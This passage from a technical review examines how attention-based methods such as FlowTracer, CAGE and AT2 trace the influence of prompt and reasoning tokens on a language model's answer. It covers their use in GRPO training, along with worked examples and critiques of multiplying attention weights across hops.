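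The released FlashTrace package makes this easy to check. Its examples use one hop, but users can set more. The package returns the prompt scores for each hop, along with the trace's share of the credit.

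## Keeping only the attention that leads to the answer

CAGE and FlashTrace mainly rank the parts of a prompt. Someone training a model may care more about which reasoning tokens carried the question's influence to the answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowTracer for this purpose. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and scores each token by how much of the flow passes through it.

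The graph has a node for every token. The edge from token $i$ to a later token $k$ has weight $W_{ik}$, the attention from $k$ to $i$ averaged over heads and layers.

### Why raw attention can't carry the flow

The attention weights of each attending token add up to 1. Sending flow forwards uses the same weights as the shares that an earlier token passes on to later tokens, and these shares don't add up to 1. In the egg example, P's outgoing weights add up to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.05, S2's to 0.7 and Q's to 0.25. The flow would therefore grow or shrink at each token depending on how much later text attends to it.

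Dong and colleagues also object that much of the flow would go to text that never affects the answer, such as filler, formatting and ideas the model later drops.

Raw weights do badly even on the egg example. If P and Q each start with 0.5, S1 receives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. S2 receives 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.4, which is also 0.5. Every later step also gets 0.5, because its incoming weights add up to 1, so its score is an average of earlier scores that are all 0.5. Even a false start that the model never used again would get 0.5.

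Dividing each token's outgoing weights by their sum would make them add up to 1, but some of the flow could still go to tokens that don't lead to the answer. Suppose the model also wrote a step D ("perhaps the shop was closed") that gives 0.9 of its attention to Q and 0.1 to P, and that no later text attends to D. Q's outgoing weights now add up to 1.15, so D would receive 0.9 / 1.15 = 78% of Q's flow, and none of that would reach the answer.

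CAGE avoids both problems because it starts at the answer and moves backwards. In that direction the weights do add up to 1, and no backward path from the answer leads to D.

### Reweighting the edges

FlowTracer therefore makes a backward pass first. It gives each token a number $h(i)$, which measures how much of the token's influence reaches the answer. For the answer itself, $h$ is 1. For every other token,

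$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\, h(k)$$

In the egg example, $h$ is 0.7 for S2, 0.76 for S1, 0.804 for P and 0.196 for Q. These are CAGE's totals again, because the formula computes the same sum over paths that CAGE and VTRACE get from a matrix inverse. FlowTracer then uses $h$ to change the weights:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

An edge keeps more of its weight if it leads to a token strongly connected to the answer. The new outgoing weights of any token with $h(i) > 0$ add up to 1, because the first formula defines $h(i)$ as the sum of the terms $W_{ik}\, h(k)$, and each new weight is one of these terms divided by $h(i)$.

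The edges to D get a weight of zero, since $h(D) = 0$. The others become:

| | To S1 | To S2 | To the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From P** | 0.851 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| **From Q** | 0.388 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| **From S1** | | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| **From S2** | | | 1 |

Dong and colleagues call this a "Doob-h-like" reweighting. Doob's h-transform, from probability theory, gives the probability of each move in a random walk, given that the walk ends in a chosen place. Here that place is the answer. The match is approximate because the original outgoing weights aren't probabilities.

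### The flow through each step

FlowTracer divides one unit of flow equally among the prompt tokens and sends it forward along the new weights. The flow through a later token is

$$f(k) = \sum_{i<k} f(i)\, W'_{ik}$$

With 0.5 each for P and Q, S1 receives 0.5 × 0.851 + 0.5 × 0.388 = 0.62. S2 receives 0.5 × 0.087 + 0.5 × 0.357 from the premises and 0.62 × 0.737 from S1, or 0.68 in total. The full unit of flow reaches the answer. The published score adds a token's inflow and outflow, which are equal for any token between question and answer, so it doubles $f$ without changing the ranking.

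S2 now ranks above S1, although S1 had the higher $h$ (0.76 against 0.70). The equal split between the premises causes the reversal. Multiplying the new weights along a path cancels all the intermediate values of $h$, which leaves

$$f(k) = h(k) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{R_{ik}}{h(i)}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompt tokens and $R_{ik}$ is the sum over all paths from prompt token $i$ to $k$. VTRACE also multiplies what reaches a token by what the token passes on. FlowTracer differs in dividing by $h(i)$, which gives every prompt token the same say however little it influenced the answer. The opening hours count as much as the eggs, and less of their influence runs through S1.

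If only 5 tokens in a 100-token prompt matter, 95% of the flow starts at tokens that don't. This may do no harm in competition maths problems, which contain little irrelevant text, but it could considerably change the ranking of the steps in a long prompt full of distractions.

For the same reason, FlowTracer ranks intermediate tokens and not prompt tokens. P and Q have equal flow because the method sets it that way. In a real prompt, later words also receive flow from earlier ones, so their scores depend partly on word order. Someone looking for the decisive premise should use $h$ instead. (Among the methods that Yuan and colleagues compared for ranking input tokens, FlowTracer did worse than VTRACE.)

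Dong and colleagues say that propagating raw attention gives too much credit to tokens near the answer that only restate a conclusion. Their reweighting doesn't prevent this. In the longer version of the egg example, where the model adds S3 ("so 18 eggs are whole"), the flow is 0.60 through S1, 0.73 through S2 and 0.70 through S3. Most of the answer's attention goes to S3, which puts it on the path from the question to the answer. S3 therefore gets more credit than the multiplication in S1, even though it computes nothing.

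### Giving some tokens more weight in training

FlowTracer's purpose is to improve reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model write several responses to the same problem, eight in this case. A program marks each one right or wrong, and a response with reward $r$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

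where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If four of the eight responses are correct, these get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the incorrect ones less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it is a key calculation or a polite opening.

FlowTracer multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow. After the model writes a response, FlowTracer runs the model over the text once more to get the attention weights, which it averages over all heads in the middle third of the layers. It takes the answer from the box that the model is instructed to use. For an 8-billion-parameter model writing up to 8,192 tokens, this took 11 seconds of a training step that lasted about 275 seconds.

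The extra weight also applies to penalties. Suppose the model correctly writes "3 × 12 = 36" but then "half of 36 is 16". S1 has a high flow, so training discourages it more strongly, even though the mistake was in S2. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that rewards based only on the final answer can't always separate useful intermediate reasoning from reasoning that supports a wrong answer. They suggest combining FlowTracer with a model that judges individual steps.

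### How much the extra hops add

Dong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on five sets of competition-style maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, for responses of up to 1,024 tokens (1K) or 8,192 tokens (8K). Every method except plain GRPO gives extra weight to some tokens, and they differ in which tokens they choose. The row for coupled one-hop attention comes from Li and colleagues. Their paper shares several authors with Dong and colleagues' paper and lists the same GRPO averages for the three settings it covers.

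| | 4B, 1K | 4B, 8K | 8B, 1K | 8B, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random tokens | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| One-hop attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| One-hop attention, coupled | 39.2 | 47.3 | 43.2 | – |
| FlowTracer | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

FlowTracer has the best average in every column, but the one-hop method achieves part of the same gain. At 1K, the one-hop method gains 1.5 points on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one, compared with 2.3 and 4.0 for FlowTracer. At 8K, the one-hop method gains 2.4 points on the smaller model, compared with 3.8 for FlowTracer. On the larger model, it gains only 0.6 of FlowTracer's 2.2 points and does no better than choosing tokens at random.

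Dong and colleagues write that FlowTracer's advantage grows with longer responses. Its gain over GRPO does rise from 2.3 to 3.8 points on the 4B model, but it falls from 4.0 to 2.2 points on the 8B model.

The comparison with one-hop attention also depends on which one-hop method is used. Dong and colleagues describe theirs as choosing tokens by their maximum attention scores, but its maths results are nearly identical to those Li and colleagues had reported for "local-chunk credit". That method picks tokens at the boundaries between phrases, where the distance the model looks back changes sharply. Li and colleagues' best version was the coupled one, which favours anchors, the tokens that later text attends to most. If an anchor is highly predictable from the words just before it, the coupled version moves part of its bonus to the token that introduced it.

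FlowTracer beats the coupled version by 0.2 points in both 1K settings and by 1.3 points for the 4B model at 8K. Their scores are 63.2 and 63.1 on the Countdown number puzzle, and 50.2 and 50.1 on a set of general reasoning questions.

Differences of 0.2 points are too small to mean much. The two papers report three averages for favouring high-entropy tokens (those where the model was least sure what to write next) with the 8B model at 1K: 40.1, 40.5 and 40.9. The settings may have differed, but the spread is four times FlowTracer's lead. Neither paper reports how much results vary between training runs. *Beyond Entropy* (2026), which tests another way of selecting tokens, averages over five runs and warns that differences on small benchmarks such as AIME, a US mathematics competition, can vary a lot. Two of the five test sets here are from AIME.

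The evidence that several hops help is therefore best for longer responses, where indirect influence should matter most, but it comes from a single comparison with the stronger one-hop method.

### Which tokens and how much weight

When Dong and colleagues gave the extra weight to the 20% of tokens with the least flow, the 8B model's accuracy at 1K fell to 34.0, below the 39.6 for random tokens. The ranking clearly separates tokens that are useful to emphasise from tokens that aren't. However, making this distinction doesn't require tracing several hops. Emphasising the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens gave 37.8 with FlowTracer and 33.1 with Li and colleagues' anchor score.

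The benefit also depends heavily on the 40% cut-off. Accuracy was 43.4 with the top 40%, but only 40.1 with the top 20% and 40.2 with the top 60%. Li and colleagues found a similar peak with their coupled method. When they multiplied the advantage of every token by 1.5, accuracy was 39.8, hardly better than plain GRPO, so the gain at 40% can't come just from larger updates. But Dong and colleagues chose the cut-off and the layers by trying several options, and report those trials on the same maths benchmarks as the main results, so the best setting's score may be partly due to luck.

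The size of the extra weight is just as delicate. These are averages for the 4B model at 1K:

| Weight on tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same for all (plain GRPO) | 37.1 |
| 1.2 for the top 40% | 38.2 |
| 1.5 for the top 40% | 39.4 |
| 1.8 for the top 40% | 37.8 |
| 2 for the top 40% | 33.3 |
| 3 for the top 40% | 29.7 |
| Proportional to flow | 28.7 |
| Based on the logarithm of flow | 37.4 |

Using the flow values directly as weights was worse than not using them at all. A few tokens carry a large part of the flow, so they dominate the updates. Taking logarithms reduces this problem, but most of the gain is still missing. Dong and colleagues conclude that flow is more reliable for ranking tokens than as a continuous weight. The values may still measure influence correctly, since a token with ten times the influence may not need a tenfold update, but these results don't support reading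 0.68 as twice as much influence as 0.34.

### Most of the gain comes from punctuation

The tokens with the most flow are often punctuation marks, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names. Nouns and verbs tend to have little. Dong and colleagues tested delimiters, such as punctuation and line breaks, separately from all other tokens, emphasising the top 40% of each group. On the 4B model at 1K, emphasising the delimiters gave 38.8 and emphasising the content tokens gave 37.6. The delimiters alone provide 1.7 points of the full method's 2.3-point gain.

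Dong and colleagues describe such tokens as hubs that gather the context and pass it on. This is plausible because the hidden state at a full stop can hold the result of the preceding sentence.

It is less clear why training should emphasise the full stop. The training update changes how likely the model is to write a full stop at that point, but the information is in the hidden state that forms after the full stop is written. Ending a sentence can be a real decision, because it settles whether the model elaborates or moves on, but in many places a full stop is the only sensible choice. Emphasising high-flow delimiters worked about as well as the one-hop method that looks for phrase boundaries (38.8 against 38.6). Dong and colleagues don't report a run that emphasises random delimiters, which would show whether the flow scores matter or just the punctuation.

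The example of flow through the word "the" raises a similar doubt. The word receives much of its flow from earlier occurrences and passes much of it on to later ones. This could carry information forward, but it could also arise because some attention heads attend to earlier copies of the current word.

The scores are stable when the form of the answer changes. On one set of maths problems, Dong and colleagues asked for the boxed answer as a full line, with an explanation or as a multiple-choice option. The top 40% of tokens overlapped by 93% to 100% with those for a plain answer. All of these formats still mark the answer with a box, which Dong and colleagues name as a limitation because an essay or a series of tool calls has no such place for the flow to end. They also expect attention to become noisier at 16,000 tokens and beyond, but they didn't test this. The lack of testing is a serious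 gap for a method meant for long reasoning, since current models often write much longer traces.

### Why better training is indirect evidence

If FlowTracer finds the tokens that carry the reasoning, emphasising them should help training. But an improvement in training doesn't prove that FlowTracer found those tokens, because training can improve for reasons unrelated to how accurately a score tracks influence.

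Training with random rewards is an extreme case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for training with correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards did little for Llama or made it worse.

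FlowTracer's results are more solid than that. Every method in the comparison used correct rewards, and emphasising random tokens barely helped. Two Llama models also improved, from 7.7 to 9.1 and from 4.8 to 5.9, but their accuracy was so low that these gains are weak evidence about long reasoning. Still, MATH-500 is one of the five test sets, and the random-reward result shows that scores can rise even when the training signal is poor.

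Quite different ways of choosing tokens also work. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives more weight to low-probability tokens. This improved maths accuracy on two Qwen models, including the 8B base model that Dong and colleagues used, without estimating how any token influenced the answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* measures how much each token's likelihood changes when the model receives information about the outcome. The tokens whose likelihood changed most were often replaceable wording, and giving them less credit improved on plain GRPO.

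A more direct check would compare flow with the effect of changing each token. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measures this effect for use in training. It replaces one token of the response with a padding token and measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. This takes an extra run of the model for every token.

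Even this measure could legitimately differ from flow. If padding replaces the "36" in S1, S2 still contains the words "half of 36 is 18", so the answer will probably stay the same. S1 would then score close to zero, although 62% of the flow passes through it. A fair test of multi-hop scores has to let the model rewrite the later steps after the change, as Dong and colleagues did in a separate experiment that blocked attention to high-flow tokens.

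## What multiplying attention weights takes for granted

A propagated score can be wrong because the edge weights don't measure how much one piece of text contributed to another, or because multiplying the weights is invalid even when they do. Researchers have argued about the weights since 2019, when most of the evidence came from small text classifiers, but they have examined the multiplication less.

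### Whether a large weight means a large contribution

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and then combine the results in a single attention layer. They argued that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

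Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving out each word. On newsgroup posts, both correlations were close to 0.1. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the attention was on the word "waste". Moving it to "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

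In a simpler network, where each position held only its own word, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation was lower in the recurrent network because its hidden states mix information from many words. The same doubt applies to transformers, whose hidden states are also mixtures.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers and rescaled the rest. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though the models often had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. When they removed several weights in order, ranking by attention changed the prediction sooner than a random order did, but ranking by gradient often changed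 it sooner still. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the test with alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text. Jain and Wallace had instead replaced the weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any network would produce them. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. On news articles, a network with uniform weights scored 0.960, and one with learned weights scored 0.964.

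Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier test. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word separately. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words matter.

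Their conclusion depends on what an explanation is for. Attention can provide a plausible account of a prediction even if other accounts exist. Multi-hop methods need more because they treat each weight as a measure of contribution, so a weight of 0.8 has to mean about twice the contribution of a weight of 0.4.

### Attention that carries almost nothing

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed one reason why a large attention weight often doesn't mean a large contribution. They measured the length of each weighted value vector, $\|a_{ij} f_j\|$, where $f_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix is applied. In BERT, the separator token between passages received very large weights but contributed little. Its weights had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the lengths of its unweighted vectors, $\|f_j\|$, so the two largely cancelled out.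 The correlation was weaker for commas and periods (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06). BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, while its attention weights hardly depended on how common a word was.

Attention sinks are the clearest case. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and similar models. Sinks also form at periods, line breaks and words with little meaning. A common explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head, and the head can put the excess weight on a token with a tiny value vector. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the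 first token had the shortest, so attending to the first token left the head nearly inactive.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives the limit on what such a head can add. Before the output matrix, the mixture at position $i$ satisfies

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big\| \le \sum_j a_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

If a sink with a vector of length 0.05 gets a weight of 0.95, and the other 0.05 goes to vectors of length 1, the weighted sum has a length of at most 0.0975. Raw attention would still give the sink 95% of the credit. If the sink is the first token, that credit goes to the prompt's opening sentence. If it is a period in the trace, the credit passes to whatever the period attended to.

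Edges based on value vectors, such as those of ALTI, VTRACE and FlashTrace, largely fix this. Deleting all sinks would be riskier. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle images, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that affects the output. Su and colleagues also describe a view that sinks act as a built-in bias, adding nearly the same vector whatever the text. Such a vector could affect the output but carry no information about which premise the model used.

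Some newer models are designed to avoid attention sinks. Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of attention by a gate that depends on the input, and GPT-OSS has a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention. Raw weights are still unsafe to use as edges in these models, because a head with a closed gate contributes nothing, however large its weights.

### Learning which heads to trust

The weights may still be useful if a method knows which heads matter. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give every head its own coefficient. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$, such as a sentence, as

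$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar a_s^{\,\ell h}$$

where $\bar a_s^{\,\ell h}$ is the attention that the response gives to the source in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's. To learn the coefficients $\theta$, they hid random halves of the sources and recorded how the probability of the response changed. This took 64,000 model runs (32 for each of 2,000 examples), but only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run.

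In one example, a model was asked about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while others attended to unrelated words. The plain average over heads scored a seemingly arbitrary word highest. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. It also worked for finding which parts of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning trace influenced the final response.

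This is good evidence that attention contains usable information about influence, but it concerns only one hop. AT2 learns from experiments that hide a source from every later position, so its scores already include influence relayed through the hidden states of intermediate steps. If those scores were used as edges, adding paths through the intermediate steps could count some of that influence twice. CAGE's perturbation edges have this problem too, since removing a sentence also changes the hidden states of everything after it.

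### Whether influence passes from step to step

Multiplying attention weights assumes that influence is transitive, meaning that if P influenced S1 and S1 influenced S2, then P influenced S2. Suppose P is "Ann is 40" and Q is "Ben has three dogs". The model combines them in S1 ("Ann is 40 and Ben has three dogs") and then writes S2 ("three dogs need three bowls"). S1 gives P a weight of 0.6 and Q a weight of 0.4. S2 gives S1 a weight of 0.9 and the question a weight of 0.1.

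| | Propagated score for S2 | Effect on S2 of changing the number |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | None |
| **Q** | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Changes the number of bowls |

If Ann were 50, S1 would be different but S2 would stay the same. Yet P gets more credit than Q, the only premise S2 used. All three weights can accurately measure what each step took from the text before it. The mistake comes from multiplying them, because a single number for S1 can't show which part of S1 the next step used.

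The same thing can happen between hidden states. Suppose P adds (0.6, 0) to the state at S1 and Q adds (0, 0.4). A later head whose value matrix reads only the second coordinate gets 0.4, all of it from Q. Weighting each edge by the length of its value vector doesn't help, because the edge from S1 to S2 does carry information, but none of it comes from P.

Transitivity can also fail when each step has only one result. In a variant of the egg problem, S1 is "3 × 12 = 36" and the next step concludes that Mia needs the large basket because 36 is more than 30. If the boxes held 11 eggs, the total would be 33 and Mia would still need the large basket, but if they held 6, the total would be 18 and she wouldn't. P's influence on the conclusion therefore depends on which change to P we consider, and a single propagated score can't express that.

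One defence of this assumption is that models often write a step because a later one depends on it. In a calculation where every step produces one number and the next step uses it, multiplication works reasonably well. The assumption is weakest for steps that list facts, restate the problem or summarise progress, since later steps usually use only part of them. Splitting the text into tokens helps when S2 attends to "three" and not to "40", but not when S2 attends to the period at the end of S1, whose hidden state may contain both facts.

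### Adding up contributions

Summing over paths treats contributions as independent. Feed-forward networks break this assumption because they respond to combinations of inputs. A unit that computes $\max(0,\ p + q - 1)$ outputs 1 when $p$ and $q$ are both 1, and 0 when either is 0. In other cases either source is enough on its own, as when two sentences state the same fact. The table shows how much an output of 1 drops when P, Q or both are missing.

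| | Without P | Without Q | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A linear model fitted to random removals gives P and Q a score of 0.5 each in all three cases. A single additive score per premise therefore can't show whether a premise was essential or had a backup. Redundancy may also explain part of Serrano and Smith's result. They point out that a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it by topic.

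Attention is not additive either. A sentence can change what a later step attends to without supplying any of the attended content. The instruction "ignore the broken eggs", for example, may work mainly by shifting attention from one number to another. Methods that start from the final attention weights take this shift as given, so they credit the number that receives attention and may miss the instruction.

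Propagation methods also fail to show when a sentence made the answer less likely. Softmax weights are never negative, so raw attention gives such a sentence positive credit. ALTI, VTRACE and CAGE set negative contributions to zero. This matters when the model questions its own reasoning. A remark such as "wait, that can't be right" may lower the probability of its final answer, and a reader looking for signs of doubt would want to find it.

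Walker and Ewetz accept losing negative scores to keep the sums stable, and note that other explanation methods suppress negative signals for similar reasons. They also point out that linear approximations are standard, as in integrated gradients and simple surrogate models.

AT2 partly supports the assumption of linearity, since its scores are additive and still predicted the effect of removing random sets of sources well. But AT2 and most surrogate models approximate the whole route from source to output at once, and researchers can check that approximation by removing sources. Multiplying attention weights along a path approximates each hop separately, and accurate approximations of the individual hops don't guarantee an accurate one for the whole path.

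### Shapley values as a defence of attention flow

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a formal argument for one of the propagation methods. The Shapley value divides a group's payoff by averaging how much each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. It meets three conditions that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard as requirements for a faithful explanation:

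- A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Two players who always add the same amount get the same share.
- A player's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values unless all players receive equal attention, and say that the proof extends easily to rollout. Leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values either, except in trivial cases. If two tokens carry the same crucial information, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, while their Shapley values would be equal and positive. They argue that attention flow scores are Shapley values if all the players are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network.

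Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, found a mistake in the proof, which assumes that blocking one token never affects how much flow another token in the same layer can send. But two tokens may share limited capacity further along. Suppose each can send 0.5 to a node that can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone adds 0.5, but once one is present, the other adds nothing. Their Shapley values are 0.25 each, while a maximum-flow algorithm may assign the whole 0.5 to one of them.

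Metzger and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value, though they acknowledge that this is trivially true. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's later proof for Generalized Attention Flow has a similar limitation.

Even a correct proof would not settle whether the scores describe the model, because the payoff is an amount of attention flow, not the model's output. In the example of Ann's age, attention flow gives P a score of min(0.6, 0.9) = 0.6 and Q a score of 0.4. P has no effect on S2, but the first condition doesn't require its score to be zero because P contributes to the flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. They explain that one might still settle for flow because exact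 Shapley values for the model's output would require testing every combination of tokens, which is impossible for all but very short texts.

### Averaging over heads and layers

Most methods that start from raw attention average it over heads. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and one of them puts 0.9 on the decisive premise. The other 31 are idle and put 0.98 on the first token and 0.001 on the premise. The average weight is 0.03 on the premise and 0.95 on the first token, so averaging hides most of the one useful head's attention to the premise. Including value vectors helps because the idle heads add little to the output. Learned coefficients also help, since AT2 can give a low coefficient to a head whose attention rarely predicts influence.

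Following each head separately through the layers is not a good alternative. Metzger and colleagues explain that each layer merges the outputs of its heads, so every head in the next layer can use any of those outputs. Head 5 in one layer has no special connection to head 5 in the next. In practice, Metzger and colleagues still found single-head results useful because heads tended to keep similar roles.

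Averaging attention weights over layers discards the order in which information moves between tokens. Suppose a path goes from P to position 40 in layer 30, and from position 40 to position 90 in layer 2. Position 90 then read from position 40 before P's information arrived there, so the path could carry that information only through the text the model generated from position 40. In a 36-layer model with equally strong edges in every layer, each move happens in a later layer than the one before in only 49% of two-hop combinations and 15% of three-hop combinations. VTRACE and FlowTracer both average over layers, so their graphs count all these combinations alike.

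Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute half each. Ferrando and colleagues criticise this, citing earlier findings that attention in BERT has relatively little effect compared with the residual. If attention's true share is a tenth, rollout moves five times too much credit between positions in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema deliberately chose simple rules that need only the attention weights and work with any transformer, and they warned readers about the simplifications. Herasimchyk and colleagues showed in a comparison that measuring the residual's share, as ALTI and FlashTrace do, is better when the hidden states are available. Text graphs such as CAGE don't use the half-and-half rule.

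### Choosing the pieces of text

Before multiplying attention weights, one has to choose what counts as a node. Whole sentences are easy to read, but they don't show which part of a sentence the next step used. Single tokens split names and numbers into fragments, whose separate scores may mean little. Metzger and colleagues suggest merging fragments such as "predict" and "ed", mainly to save computing time. For a single hop, the choice may not matter much, since AT2's coefficients were learned on tokens and also worked on sentences. Over several hops, the choice changes the number of paths and what each node can contain.

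Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that adding the raw attention weights of two tokens doesn't generally give a meaningful score for the pair, because the usefulness of one may depend on the other. In a sentence saying that some eggs are not broken, for example, neither "not" nor "broken" conveys much about the state of the eggs without the other.

Credit also tends to collect at hubs in token graphs, which are tokens with many strong connections. A period that attends to ten earlier tokens and receives attention from ten later ones lies on 100 two-hop paths. If every token gives half of its attention to punctuation, only an eighth of the credit travels three hops without reaching a punctuation mark. A punctuation mark spreads the credit it receives over whatever it attended to, which blurs the difference between relevant and irrelevant sources.

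The period deserves some of this credit if it summarises its sentence. Dong and colleagues suggest that the delimiters FlowTracer ranks high do this. But a period can also be an attention sink, and raw attention looks the same in both cases. The size of the period's value vector helps distinguish them, but it doesn't show which facts a later step took from the summary.

### How errors grow with the number of hops

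Small errors in edge weights can become large ones over a long path. If every weight on a ten-hop path is 20% too high, the product is 6.2 times the correct value, and if every weight is 20% too low, the product is 11% of it. Random errors partly cancel when many paths contribute, but systematic errors, such as excess attention to recent text or punctuation, shift the products of all paths in the same direction.

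Normalising the rows, as CAGE does, limits the damage. Suppose that in each generated sentence's row, at most a share $\delta$ of the weight is on the wrong sentences. Imagine two walkers going backwards from the answer, one following the correct weights and the other following the estimated ones. They can be paired so that they make the same move with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every hop. The chance that they ever separate is then at most $\delta$ times the expected number of hops, so

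$$\text{share of credit on the wrong premises} \le \delta \times \text{expected number of hops}$$

In the egg example, the walker makes one hop from the answer, then passes through S2 with probability 0.70 and S1 with probability 0.76, so it makes 2.46 hops on average. If 5% of each row is misplaced, at most 12% of the credit can end up on the wrong premise. P has 0.804 of the credit and Q has 0.196, so reversing their order would take a shift of at least 0.304, which requires errors of more than 12% in the rows. With an average of 20 hops, 5% errors would make the limit useless, since all the credit could be wrong.

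This limit assumes that a correct set of weights exists and that multiplying them would give the right answer. It therefore covers errors in the edges but not cases where influence is not transitive.

### What better edges repair

The table compares three improvements on raw attention.

| Problem | Value-vector edges | Learned head coefficients | Removing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight on a tiny vector | Mostly solved | Partly solved | Mostly solved |
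| Idle heads in the average | Mostly solved | Mostly solved | Solved |
| Text that changes where the model looks | Not solved | Partly solved | Solved for one hop |
| Text that makes the output less likely | Not solved, because methods set it to zero | Scores can be negative | Measured, but CAGE sets it to zero |
| Two sources that can replace each other | Both can get credit | Both can get credit | Both can score zero |
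| A step that uses only part of an earlier one | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

Removing text is usually reliable for sinks, but it can fail because a model can depend on a sink that carries little information. Su and colleagues report that memory-saving methods have to keep the first tokens, or the model's performance collapses. A removal test could therefore give a formatting marker a very high score.

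The problem in the last row is the most serious for multi-hop methods because it concerns the multiplication itself. Even if we measured the edges from P to S1 and from S1 to S2 more accurately, we still wouldn't know whether S2 used what came from P. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends treating attention patterns as hypotheses and testing them by removing parts of the model. For a path through a reasoning trace, the corresponding test is to change P and let the model rewrite the later steps.

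## Measuring influence between reasoning steps by intervention

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on the sentences a model writes before its answer. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek, and 10 problems from the MATH collection that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

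"Thought Anchors" defines a thought anchor as a sentence with an unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning trace. The paper uses three methods to find anchors, which are having the model rewrite text, blocking attention and measuring attention. Rewriting and blocking change something and measure the effect, so they can serve as a standard for scores computed from attention.

### Letting the model write the rest again

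To measure a sentence's importance by resampling, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that begin just after it and 100 that begin just before it. In the latter, the model writes something else in the sentence's place. It often writes nearly the same thing again, so they kept only the continuations whose replacement differed in meaning, which they judged with a small model that compares sentences. They then compared the final answers using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

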